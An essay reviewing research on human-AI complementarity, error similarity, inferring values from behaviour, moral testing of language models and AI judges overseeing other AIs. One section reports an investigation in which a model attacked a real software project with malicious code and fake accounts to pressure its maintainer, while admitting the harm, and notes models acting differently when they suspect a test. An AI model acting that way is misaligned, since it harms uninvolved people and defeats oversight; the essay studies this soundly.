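Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, found a similar pattern on questions of value. Participants made hard choices about which patient should get a kidney, either without AI or with an AI whose recommendations reflected values similar or dissimilar to their own. The dissimilar AI changed their decisions more overall, but a given disagreement was more likely to change their minds if it came from the similar AI. These choices have no true answer, so the greater willingness to follow the similar AI can't count as over-reliance in the usual sense.

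People say they trust an AI more when it seems to share their values. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, gave 89 people a questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and achievement. Each person got advice from five AI agents about entering a building to rescue a hostage. All five warned of traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, but each added suggestions that reflected a different pair of the person's values, ranging from the most important pair to the least important.

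People trusted agents more when they thought the agents' values were closer to their own (a correlation of 0.46). More than 72 percent said they would take the agent they had rated highest on both trust and value similarity into the building. But the experiment failed to control how similar the agents seemed. People saw the agent designed to match their third and fourth values as more similar to them than the one designed to match their first and second. The result is therefore only a correlation, and it may arise partly because people who liked an agent's advice rated that agent highly on everything.

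The effect may also depend on the stakes. In a simulation in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a person's trust in a robot with different values stayed high when the risk was low but fell when the risk was high. Even when the two had the same values, trust was generally low if both were extremely averse to risk, because the robot's caution looked excessive in the short term.

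These experiments measure what people believe and do. None of them shows that an AI deserves more trust because it seems similar, and some of the similarity was only apparent.

### Trusting the process instead of the AI

A patient usually can't tell what diagnosis the doctor or the program would have reached alone. Ferrario and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that the patient should ask whether the doctor and the program, working together in a particular way, form a reliable process. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On this view, a record of complementarity is evidence that the process is reliable.

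Besides complementarity, they would also ask whether the hospital has validated the process on the right kind of patients, trains its staff, watches for errors and tells users about updates. Complementarity is not necessary, since no team can beat an AI that is always right. An AI that is unreliable alone can still be part of a reliable process if people check it well enough. In one of their examples, a mathematics student named Jack uses a free chatbot but tests its steps against his textbook. His classmate Lloyd has some reason to believe the answers Jack and the chatbot reach together, because Jack has a history of catching its mistakes, though Lloyd would have more reason if someone had validated the chatbot.

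This is a sensible answer for AIs that err in unfamiliar ways, because it depends on whether anyone catches the errors, not on whether they look human. But it isn't clear why Lloyd should care about complementarity. He needs to know how often the joint answers are right. If they are right 96 percent of the time, he has good reason to believe them, even if the chatbot alone would have been right 97 percent. Ferrario and colleagues reply, in effect, that a record of complementarity shows that either party alone would have been less reliable. That helps a hospital decide whether to keep both involved, but it is less help to a patient deciding whether to believe the result.

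Past success may also stop being a good guide when the AI or its users change. Ferrario and colleagues accept this, so they ask for monitoring and records of updates. They also discuss objections by the philosopher Alvarado, who stresses that a system's internal properties matter and that its failures are hard to diagnose from outside. They answer that knowing how a system works internally is useful but often optional, and that monitoring can make failures detectable. Monitoring works better for common mistakes than for rare and very harmful ones, since several of the rare ones may have to occur at a hospital before its records show a pattern.

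The gain must also justify the time and resources it takes. If the radiologist raises the program's accuracy from 85 to 87 percent and spends five minutes on each scan, she spends a little over four hours for each mistake she prevents. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that institutions set a minimum gain per unit of resources spent and explain how they chose it. In their example of a forensic lab, an examiner and a voice-recognition tool usually agree, and more discussion would delay court cases for very little improvement. The lab can still be highly reliable because it uses the tool only in conditions where it has been validated, and other experts review the work.

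They advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, because a hospital could meet it by buying a worse program. With a program that is 85 percent accurate on its own, the radiologist reaches 83 percent, so the hospital fails. If it bought a program that is 81 percent accurate and she reached 82 percent, the hospital would pass, but its patients would get more wrong diagnoses.

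## Does behaving like people show that an AI shares their values?

Some researchers hope to learn about an AI's values from the mistakes it makes. The reasoning has two steps:

1. An AI that makes the same mistakes as people processes information as people do.
2. An AI that processes information as people do shares their values.

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues come close to arguing that behaving like people shows an AI shares their values. Modern AI systems are too large and complex for people to interpret directly, so the researchers look for another way to find out how well a system fits human values. They suggest that measuring how similarly people and AI systems process information "may be able to achieve these same ends". Comparing a program's internal states with a brain's is expensive, so they measure similarity through shared errors instead. They say the weak agreement they found between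 people and image classifiers raises concerns about whether the classifiers share people's values.

They don't claim that either step is certain, but misread photographs are a reason to worry about an AI's values only if both steps at least tend to hold.

Inferring shared values from similar behavior is appealing because it works fairly well between people. If a radiologist sees a new colleague misread the same scans she does, she can reasonably guess that he looks for the same signs, since he has the same kind of eyes and brain and probably similar training. She may also guess that he wants to help patients, because most doctors do. Both guesses depend mostly on what she already knows about doctors, and she knows much less about an AI program.

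### Do the same mistakes mean the same processing?

*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) retells an example from Guest and Martin (2023), *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*. Two clocks look identical from the outside, but one is digital inside and the other is analogue. Quite different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, which philosophers call multiple realisability.

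Two clocks can share an error for different reasons. Suppose a digital clock and an analogue clock are both ten minutes slow this afternoon, the digital one because someone set it wrong and the analogue one because its spring is weak. Comparing them today would show perfect error agreement, but by tomorrow the analogue clock will have fallen further behind, while the digital one will still be ten minutes slow.

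Hard cases make coincidences like this common. In the earlier example of 25 misleading scans, the radiologist and the program had an error consistency of 0.62 only because the same scans were difficult for both.

Guest and Martin find the same weakness in arguments about brains. Researchers who compare neural networks with people often argue that if a model's results correlate with human behaviour or brain activity, the model does what humans do. They then find such a correlation and conclude that their model does what humans do. The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone would defend its first premise if they saw it written down. It is plausible that a model that does what humans do will produce similar results, but inferring a similar mechanism from similar results is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. For example, rain makes a street wet, but a wet street doesn't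 prove that it has rained, because a street-cleaning lorry may have passed.

They also point out that researchers apply the premise inconsistently. If similar results guaranteed similar processing, a model that processes images differently from people could not produce similar results. Yet changes to a photograph that are too slight for a person to notice can make a network classify an obvious panda as a gibbon. Researchers who see this usually conclude that the network needs better training or that the mistake is more human than it looks, and seldom that the network's earlier match with people was uninformative.

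In a related objection, Bowers and colleagues argued in 2022 that networks can predict human errors and brain activity on standard image sets while having little in common with human vision, because those sets don't test which image features the predictions depend on.

### When a match is good evidence

Similar behaviour is still some evidence of shared values. Guest and Martin accept that a good model of human thinking has to fit the data, and they say in a footnote that they don't recommend applying deductive rules to problems of induction. A wet street, for example, is some evidence of rain, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often streets are wet for other reasons.

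The same calculation works for the radiologist and the program. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the program reads scans as she does, and that if it does, their errors will match closely 90 percent of the time. If the scans are so blurred that even a very different program's errors would match hers closely 60 percent of the time, a close match raises the probability that the program reads scans as she does from 10 to only 14 percent. If a very different program would match her that closely only 5 percent of the time, the probability rises to 67 percent. So the choice of test cases matters as much as the degree of agreement.

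The best measured support for the link between errors and processing comes from Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, who found a correlation between image models' shared errors and the similarity of their internal states. But they compared only pairs of models, which are much more likely to be similar to begin with than a person and a program are. The correlations were also weaker when the researchers pooled different collections of images, which suggests that the same score can mean different things on different material.

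A better method is to change the input and predict what will happen. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) replied to Bowers and colleagues in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, stressing that neural networks, unlike most psychological theories, make testable predictions about any image. Researchers can therefore design images for which rival explanations predict different answers. The cue conflict images described earlier do this by setting shape against texture. Xu, Dickens and colleagues note that distorting texture or overall shape harms systems to different degrees, depending on the cues they use.

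One could test whether the radiologist and the program both mistake a certain fold of tissue for a tear. If they do, removing the fold from the image should correct both their answers, and adding it to an image of a healthy knee should mislead both. These results would show that they use the same cue, though they might still process it differently. Each further prediction that holds for both leaves fewer ways for them to differ.

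### Does the same processing mean the same values?

Even a perfect measure of how an AI processes information would not by itself show whether it shares people's values. Two doctors who both want to find every tumour may read scans differently, and miss different tumours, just because they trained on different equipment.

By contrast, a swindler selling a worthless painting has to know what the buyer will notice and what she will overlook. The more his perception and reasoning resemble hers, the better he can predict this and cheat her. He may have been fooled by the same kind of forgery himself.

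Copying people's errors can take an AI further from what those people value. Suppose 200 people who would repay a loan apply to a bank, 100 from the north of a city and 100 from the south. The loan officers believe in treating both districts equally, but they wrongly refuse 30 applicants from the north and only 10 from the south. One program learns to copy their decisions. A second learns from complete records of who repays, though a real bank would not have these for the people it refused. The second program wrongly refuses 10 applicants from each district, and its errors within each district are independent of the officers' errors.

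| | Wrongly refused, north | Wrongly refused, south | Error consistency with the officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | 30 | 10 | – |
| Program that copies the officers | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| Program that learns from repayment | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The copying program has the highest possible error agreement with the officers, and it reproduces their bias. The other program has no more error agreement with them than expected by chance, but it comes closer to the equal treatment the officers say they want.

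Two systems that processed all information alike would have the same values if "information processing" covers everything that happens in the mind, including what a person cares about. Mistakes about photographs are far too little evidence of likeness in that broad sense, because they concern only how someone recognises objects. They are more relevant if the phrase covers only perception, but the example of the swindler shows that two systems can perceive alike and have different values. The argument seems strong only if we use the narrow meaning in the first step and the broad one in the second.

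Processing information as people do may at least help an AI act on human values once it has them, though it would be just as useful to an AI trying to cheat people. A system can't deliberately avoid causing pain if it can't recognise pain, and one that uses the same categories as people is more likely to understand an instruction as they meant it.

### Why choices alone do not reveal goals

An AI's choices, like its mistakes, may be a poor guide to its values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even knowing all of someone's choices is not enough to determine their goals. They were studying the reverse problem, in which an AI watches people to learn what they want, but the reasoning applies to any agent that may not be perfectly rational.

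A reward function can describe an agent's goals by giving a number to every action in every situation. A planner, which contains all of the agent's skill, biases and lapses, turns that reward function into choices. The resulting policy is a complete list of what the agent would do in each situation. An observer who knows the policy has to work out both the reward function and the planner.

Suppose our radiologist reads scans carefully in the morning and misses some tears when she is tired. At least five explanations fit her behaviour:

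| What she wants | How she turns it into choices |
|---|---|
| To find tears | Sensibly, but with lapses when she is tired |
| To miss tears | By doing what someone with the opposite aim and the same lapses would do |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly rationally |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | As irrationally as possible |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that ignore what she wants |

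The first row combines a reward function *R* with a planner *p*. The second combines −*R* with the reversed planner −*p*, and the two reversals cancel out. All five rows predict the same reading of every scan she could see, so watching her for longer can't help distinguish them.

It is easy to prove the general result that every reward function is compatible with every possible pattern of behaviour. For any reward function and any policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the policy, as in the last row. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result by Everitt and colleagues about how badly an AI acting on the agent's behalf could do. Whatever the AI does, its loss is at least half the greatest possible loss under some reward function that is compatible with everything observed.

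Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that Occam's razor doesn't work here, even though most readers will feel that the first row is the natural explanation and the others are contrived. Scientists often use this principle to choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

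Suppose the program for the first row takes 10,000 bits. Running its planner on its reward function produces the radiologist's policy. The third row's reward function gives 1 for whatever that policy does and 0 for everything else, which takes only a few more lines of code, perhaps 50 bits. The third row therefore needs at most about 10,050 bits, and possibly far fewer if there is a shorter way to describe her behaviour directly. The second row needs only a few bits more than the first, to reverse two signs. A preference for short programs therefore can't distinguish wanting to find tears from wanting to miss them.

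Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the contrived ones, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include how much of each price was due to bias. Such judgments vary between cultures, between individuals and even within the same person on different occasions, so the behaviour alone doesn't seem to contain the answer. Their results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

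### Ways out of the problem

People guess each other's goals all the time and often agree, so there must be some way to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and think a few of them might be enough for an AI to learn the rest from data.

A common assumption is that people choose with some randomness but pick better options more often. This rules out the possibility that the radiologist wants to miss tears, because she would then be choosing the worse option nearly every time. But the method treats every regular mistake as a preference. If she always overlooks tears at the edge of the scan, it will infer that she doesn't care about those. Researchers have tried to correct for this by adding particular biases to the model, such as short-sighted planning,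 and estimating them together with the person's preferences, which helps if they have included the right biases.

What people say about their choices can also help show what they value. When the radiologist learns that she missed a tear, she may say she wishes she had seen it. But her remark is also behaviour, and someone who wanted to miss tears might say the same. It is informative only if we assume that people usually mean what they say about themselves. That assumption is reasonable for most people but much riskier for a language model that has learned from an enormous number of human remarks.

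Researchers can also inspect an AI's internal workings. If they found that a program compares possible outcomes before acting, they could reject the explanation that it runs on fixed habits. Choosing between *R* and −*R* would be harder. A program that calculates a number for each outcome and picks the lowest could be described as having a reward and a reversed planner, but most engineers would call the number a cost, so some of the ambiguity may be about wording.

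The theorem is also less alarming for someone testing an AI than it may seem, because it assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. Anyone who knew what an AI would do in every situation could decide whether to use it without working out what it wants. In practice, testers see only a small sample of its behaviour. An employee who is always honest and one who is honest only when auditors visit look the same during an audit. More and better-chosen tests reduce this problem, but not the one in the theorem.

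The theorem matters most when an AI has to learn people's goals and then pursue them better than people can. If the AI concluded that everything the radiologist does reflects what she wants, it would mistake her lapses for goals. It would then miss the same tears she misses when she is tired, and its error agreement with her would be perfect.

### Moral questions and language models

Questions about right and wrong seem to test values more directly than photographs or scans do. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios and found a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 American adults judged moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. They rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than people's on almost every dimension, including virtue and intelligence.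 Both models are now several generations old.

Even with a correlation this high, a model's ratings can differ seriously from people's. Suppose people rate three acts −3, 0 and 2 on a scale from −4 to 4, and a model rates them −1, 2 and 4. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet the model rates a serious wrong as only slightly bad and a neutral act as fairly good. Averages also hide disagreement among people. If half of them rate an act −4 and half rate it 4, a model that rates it 0 matches the average but differs from every person by 4 points.

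Later studies tested whether irrelevant changes to a question alter models' answers. Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People did not show this bias. A model with it might answer "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes models' moral decisions as brittle and inconsistent, particularly where values conflict.

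Inconsistency does not prove that a model lacks human values, because people are inconsistent too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values. It is more useful to compare how often rewording a question changes the model's answers and people's answers, and to check whether the same rewordings affect both. Cheung and colleagues' result is informative because it includes that comparison.

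*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. A student who has memorised the answers to an ethics exam performs well on it but may not be competent, and a new question would reveal the difference.

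Language models are a lot like that student. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that "you can perform well but not understand". The models have effectively memorised the standard test questions and what experts have written about them. The paper therefore calls for questions that no model has seen before, designed to make the expected answer hard to guess. One of its examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. The paper also describes models giving different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but he says future ones might be.

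Many existing tests can't show whether an AI shares people's values. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar say in *Beyond Verdicts* that these tests mainly check whether models match human judgments. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) add in *Discerning What Matters* that the scenarios usually highlight the morally important features already, and that researchers rarely test whether a model recognises when it needs more information. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a redundancy plan, for example, may not mention that everyone on the list is over 55. A model could do well on textbook dilemmas and still not notice that this list raises a moral question.

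Newer tests grade the reasoning as well as the answer. In *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that models' scores on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict how well they reasoned about moral questions. The models also favoured particular moral theories, such as the utilitarian view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Chiu and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training. A model could therefore agree with people about most cases but disagree when the theory it favours leads to a conclusion few people would accept.

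Even if a test could establish that an AI is morally competent, the AI might still lack good values. Our swindler may know which considerations make a sale dishonest. He could pass a demanding ethics exam, giving his reasons and spotting every hidden detail, and then go back to selling forgeries.

### What models say and what they do

A recent investigation found a similar gap between judgment and action in AI agents. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated replays the model often continued the attack in situations where it said,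 when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

The researchers paused the replay just before the attack and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on to continue. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With about four of these, the model said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

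Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked while saying, when asked, that the attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The researchers had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, so these rates don't show how often the models would attack in ordinary use.

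The attacks don't necessarily show that the models don't care about harming people. Mythos 5 often claimed during the attacks that its target was simulated, and gave poor reasons for it. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also use. The fault could lie in its goals or in reasoning that conveniently removed the obstacle to its task, much as the radiologist's missed tears could reflect what she wants or how she pursues it. But the written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57 percent of the attacks, depending on the model.

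The targets in the replays really were simulated, so a model that suspected this was correct, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating harmful behaviour in such tests as important evidence, partly because the original attack was on a real person whom the model had wrongly described as simulated.

### What would be better evidence

Better tests would change one feature of a situation at a time and check whether the AI responds only to the features that matter. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want tests that vary both relevant and irrelevant features. A model that had only learned to condemn lying would get the surprise party wrong, and one that responded to accidents of wording might change its verdict when the day changed.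 *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* applies part of this idea to dilemmas about self-driving cars. It estimates how much each of nine features, such as the number of people at risk or their age, shifts a model's choices, and compares the results with people's. Two systems that usually reach the same verdict can still give very different weight to age.

People's first answers include their lapses and biases, so a better standard for comparison is what they would still defend after seeing the relevant facts. The loan officers might withdraw most of the 30 refusals from the north if asked about them, and a program should get no credit for copying the withdrawn ones. But people will still disagree after careful thought, and moral norms differ between cultures. Haas and colleagues think clever test design can't remove this problem, and suggest that tests may have to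 be specific to each culture.

Evidence about values should also include what an AI does when acting well makes its goal harder to reach. The attack on the software project was informative because it offered the model a way to complete a difficult task, and nobody had asked it an ethical question. Testers could build many such situations and vary whether harm would help with the task, whether the people affected are real, and whether anyone seems to be watching. This would distinguish a model that avoids harm only when it recognises a test from one that avoids harm in general. Models' awareness of being tested already makes this difficult. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from part of their analysis because it was too aware that the situation was simulated. They also think that Claude Opus 5.5 may have attacked less than earlier Anthropic models partly because it more often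 suspected a test of its alignment.

When a model's behaviour is ambiguous, researchers could learn more by examining its internal representations, especially if they alter them instead of only observing them. Suppose a model refuses to attack, and researchers think it does so because it represents the target as a person who would be harmed. If they are right, suppressing that representation should make the model more willing to attack, while suppressing an unrelated one should not. The same experiment should also reveal whether the refusal depends instead on signs that the model is being tested.

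Bad results on all these tests will be easier to interpret than good ones. As *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* explains for models of the mind, we can infer similar behaviour from a similar mechanism, but not the reverse, so a failure to behave similarly counts against the mechanism. By the same reasoning, an AI that cares about not harming people should refuse to harm someone it recognises as real. If it attacks, either it doesn't care enough or something went wrong in its reasoning, and researchers can investigate which. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the AI may share the value or may have another reason to refuse that the test did not rule out.

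## Should an AI be built to err like people or unlike them?

A psychologist who wants a computer model of how radiologists see needs one that misreads the same scans they do, while a hospital that wants a second opinion needs an AI that misreads different ones. An AI can share its user's goals and still make different errors. Steyvers and colleagues, who noted the conflict between these two needs, suggest making AI advice more independent of human judgment by building an AI that works by different mechanisms from people's or by changing what its training rewards.

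### Training for the team's accuracy

Developers usually train a program to be as accurate as possible by itself. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, train it to make the team accurate, which lets it neglect cases that people handle well. For each case, the program either answers or pays a cost *c* to consult a person, so this is a form of deferral. With a standard logarithmic penalty for errors, the simpler of their two versions minimises this loss:

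loss = −log(*qh* + (1 − *q*)*m*) + *cq*

Here *m* is the probability the program gives to the correct answer, and *h* is 1 if the person answered correctly and 0 if not. The program also learns *q*, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for cases where it should consult the person.

Suppose more training on one kind of scan would raise *m* from 0.6 to 0.9. This reduces the loss by only 0.03 if *q* is 0.9 and the radiologist is right, but by 0.41 if *q* is 0.2 and she is wrong. Training therefore improves the program most on the scans it will have to read without her.

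Wilder and colleagues tested this with recorded human answers to two tasks, sorting galaxies into five types and finding cancer in images of lymph nodes. They compared joint training with the usual approach of first training the program for its own accuracy and then working out when it should consult a person. The table shows how much joint training reduced the total loss (errors plus a penalty for consulting) in their second version, which estimates the value of a person's answer before asking for it.

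| Task | Program | Average reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 38.9% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 50 units | 9.0% |
| Lymph nodes | One layer | 4.5% |
| Lymph nodes | Two layers, 20 units | 1.8% |
| Lymph nodes | Two layers, 50 units | 0.03% |

The simplest programs gained most, because they can learn only part of a task, so it matters more which part they learn. Much larger models would probably gain less, except on tasks that are also hard for them.

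Joint training made the program's errors less like people's. In the lymph node images, a group of 10 percent of the cases accounted for 68 percent of the pathologists' errors. The ordinary program misread 29 percent of that group, and the jointly trained program misread none. But it made more errors than the ordinary program on images that the pathologists almost always read correctly. There were only 127 images in total, so the group had about 13, and the improvement there was roughly four images.

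### Accuracy where people will accept the advice

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, study the more common arrangement in which the person sees the program's answer first, then accepts it or solves the problem alone. In their main example, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a point. A person who solves the problem alone gives up half a point but always gets the right answer. A sensible person should then accept the program's answer whenever its confidence is at least 75 percent. Below that, the person will solve the problem alone whatever the program answers, so losing accuracy there is worthwhile if it makes the program more accurate where people will accept its advice.

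The researchers trained programs to maximise the team's expected points, and this score rose on most of their six datasets. However, on all four real datasets (two on credit, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital), the points the team would actually have earned fell. One reason may be that a program can raise the expected score by giving a higher probability to answers it already had right, which earns the team no extra points.

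On one of the credit datasets, the retrained program was never confident enough for the simulated person to accept its advice, so the person solved every case and earned 0.50 points per case, compared with 0.575 with the ordinary program. The most accurate AI is not always the best teammate, and retraining did produce a gain on an artificial dataset designed to illustrate this. But these results give no reason to use the method on real cases.

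### Agreeing in order to be believed

An AI trained to help where people are weak may also lose their trust. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) model this risk in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, drawing on experiments such as Lu and Yin's. In their model, people ignore the AI when they are confident. When they are unsure, they follow it with a probability equal to the share of their confident cases on which it agreed with them.

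Suppose the radiologist is unsure about 40 scans. She would read 24 of them correctly, and the program would read 36 correctly. If the program agrees with her on every scan she is confident about, she will always follow it when unsure and get 36 right. If it agrees with her on only 70 percent of the scans she is confident about, she will follow it 70 percent of the time when unsure and get about 32 right.

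Amin and colleagues therefore train two programs, one to agree with people where they are confident and the other to be accurate where they are unsure. The person sees advice from whichever program is more confident. The researchers tested this on photographs of everyday objects and dog breeds, using a pilot study to simulate people's answers and their own model to simulate how people would use the advice. People alone were right 65.1 percent of the time.

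| Program | Program alone | Person with program |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree with confident people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to help unsure people | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One program trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between the two specialists | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The program trained to help unsure people achieves complementarity, but the team is only 0.1 points better than the ordinary program alone. The system that switches between specialists produces the best team, but adding the person makes it 7.5 points less accurate. The researchers also stopped training the programs early, at about human accuracy, so that people would have something to contribute. A fully trained ordinary program would probably have done better.

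My more basic worry is that the program that learns to agree learns from people's wrong answers as well as their right ones, so it will tend to agree with the radiologist when she is confidently wrong. Trust gained this way is unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' proposed test, because it rewards agreement instead of accuracy. In the model, false agreement does no direct harm because confident people never change their minds, but a real radiologist might have looked again if the program had disagreed.

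### Training for human likeness

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues suggest adding their error measures as a term in a program's training to make its mistakes more like people's. In a human-AI team, rewarding misclassification agreement would encourage the program to repeat people's wrong answers, so fewer of the errors they share would show up as disagreements. Rewarding class-level error similarity instead could make the program's mistakes more familiar without making it err on the same cases as people.

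Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, changed how image models represent pictures internally instead of targeting their errors. Their method has three steps:

1. Take a large collection of human judgments about which of three pictures is the odd one out, and adjust an image model to predict them. The adjusted model, called the teacher, matched people's choices 62 percent of the time, up from 44 percent. People disagree with one another too much for any model to exceed about 67 percent.
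2. Have the teacher judge ten million new sets of three pictures, giving a probability that each pair is the most similar.
3. Train other image models to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

Before this training, one standard model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it represented them as similar to other animals. The training also raised accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons where models learned from a single labelled example of each category. On photographs that tend to fool image models but not people, accuracy rose for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

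These tests show that the models became more accurate, but not whether they now make mistakes on the same pictures as people. A program can become more like people if it stops making mistakes that only it makes, or if it starts making mistakes that people make. The table applies each kind of change to eight scans in World A.

| | World A | Program stops making 8 of its own mistakes | Program starts making 8 of the radiologist's mistakes |
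|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 76 | 68 |
| Only the human right | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Only the AI right | 17 | 17 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| AI's total | 85 | 93 | 77 |
| Perfect chooser | 97 | 97 | 89 |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Both changes raise error consistency. The first leaves the radiologist less to contribute, but no hospital should object to a program that makes fewer mistakes. Only the second conflicts with the advice of Steyvers and colleagues. The gains on photographs that fool models but not people look like the first kind of change. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgment is full of flaws and want future work to learn from human knowledge without copying those flaws.

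### Can a little likeness be worse than none?

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 human judgments of how similar pictures are. The models most like people were best at learning new categories from a few examples, but the models least like people also tended to do better than those in the middle.

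Their theory explains this with a teacher who describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it more like a dog than a chair?" Each answer carries about 0.53 bits of useful information if the teacher and the student agree on 90 percent of such comparisons, 0.19 bits if they agree on 75 percent, and none if they agree on 50 percent. At 10 percent agreement, each answer again carries 0.53 bits, because a student who knows that most answers are the reverse of its own view can flip them.

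The experiment doesn't quite test this theory, which puts the worst point at 50 percent agreement. The researchers instead tested whether models did better the further they were from the average model. All the models in one family, called BEiT, had very low similarity to people and learned well from few examples, so the good results among the models least similar to people may be partly due to that family's design or training. The study also compares existing models, whereas Muttenthaler and colleagues changed the models and measured the effect. Their results are therefore better evidence that making a model more like people helps it learn.

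Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out that human representations may not help in fields such as protein folding and drug design, where a model should learn the structure of the problem instead. Even among image tasks, the link between similarity and learning was weaker for handwritten digits than for photographs of objects.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

Making AI systems more like people may also make them more like one another. The models that Muttenthaler and colleagues trained represented pictures quite differently before the training and much more similarly afterwards. This could be partly because they all learned from the same teacher. But Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that the features of image networks that best match human brain activity are those shared by networks of very different designs.

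Similarity between AI systems matters when one checks another's work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure, CAPA, extends error consistency by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probabilities that models give to every option instead of just their top choices.

To find the observed agreement on a question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the results. This is the chance that they would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its probabilities. The average over all questions is then compared with chance. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of *a* and *b*, and each question has *k* options, the formulas are:

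chance agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) / (*k* − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For two models that average 0.7 on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.25.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. One Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 versus 41 percent).

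Some of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They measured accuracy on the multiple-choice versions, so some of the remaining correlation could still reflect differences in the quality of the written answers. Even so, the result fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that a judge tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself. Using a judge from another company is therefore not enough if its errors are similar to those of the model it judges.

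Differences between models also helped when one trained another. The researchers trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones that had already specialised in the task. On average, this raised the stronger models' accuracy from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, above the weaker models' 79.2. The gains were larger when the two models were less similar, though controlling for the gap in their accuracy weakened the correlation between similarity and gain from −0.85 to −0.35.

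Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and changing the architecture did not seem to prevent it.

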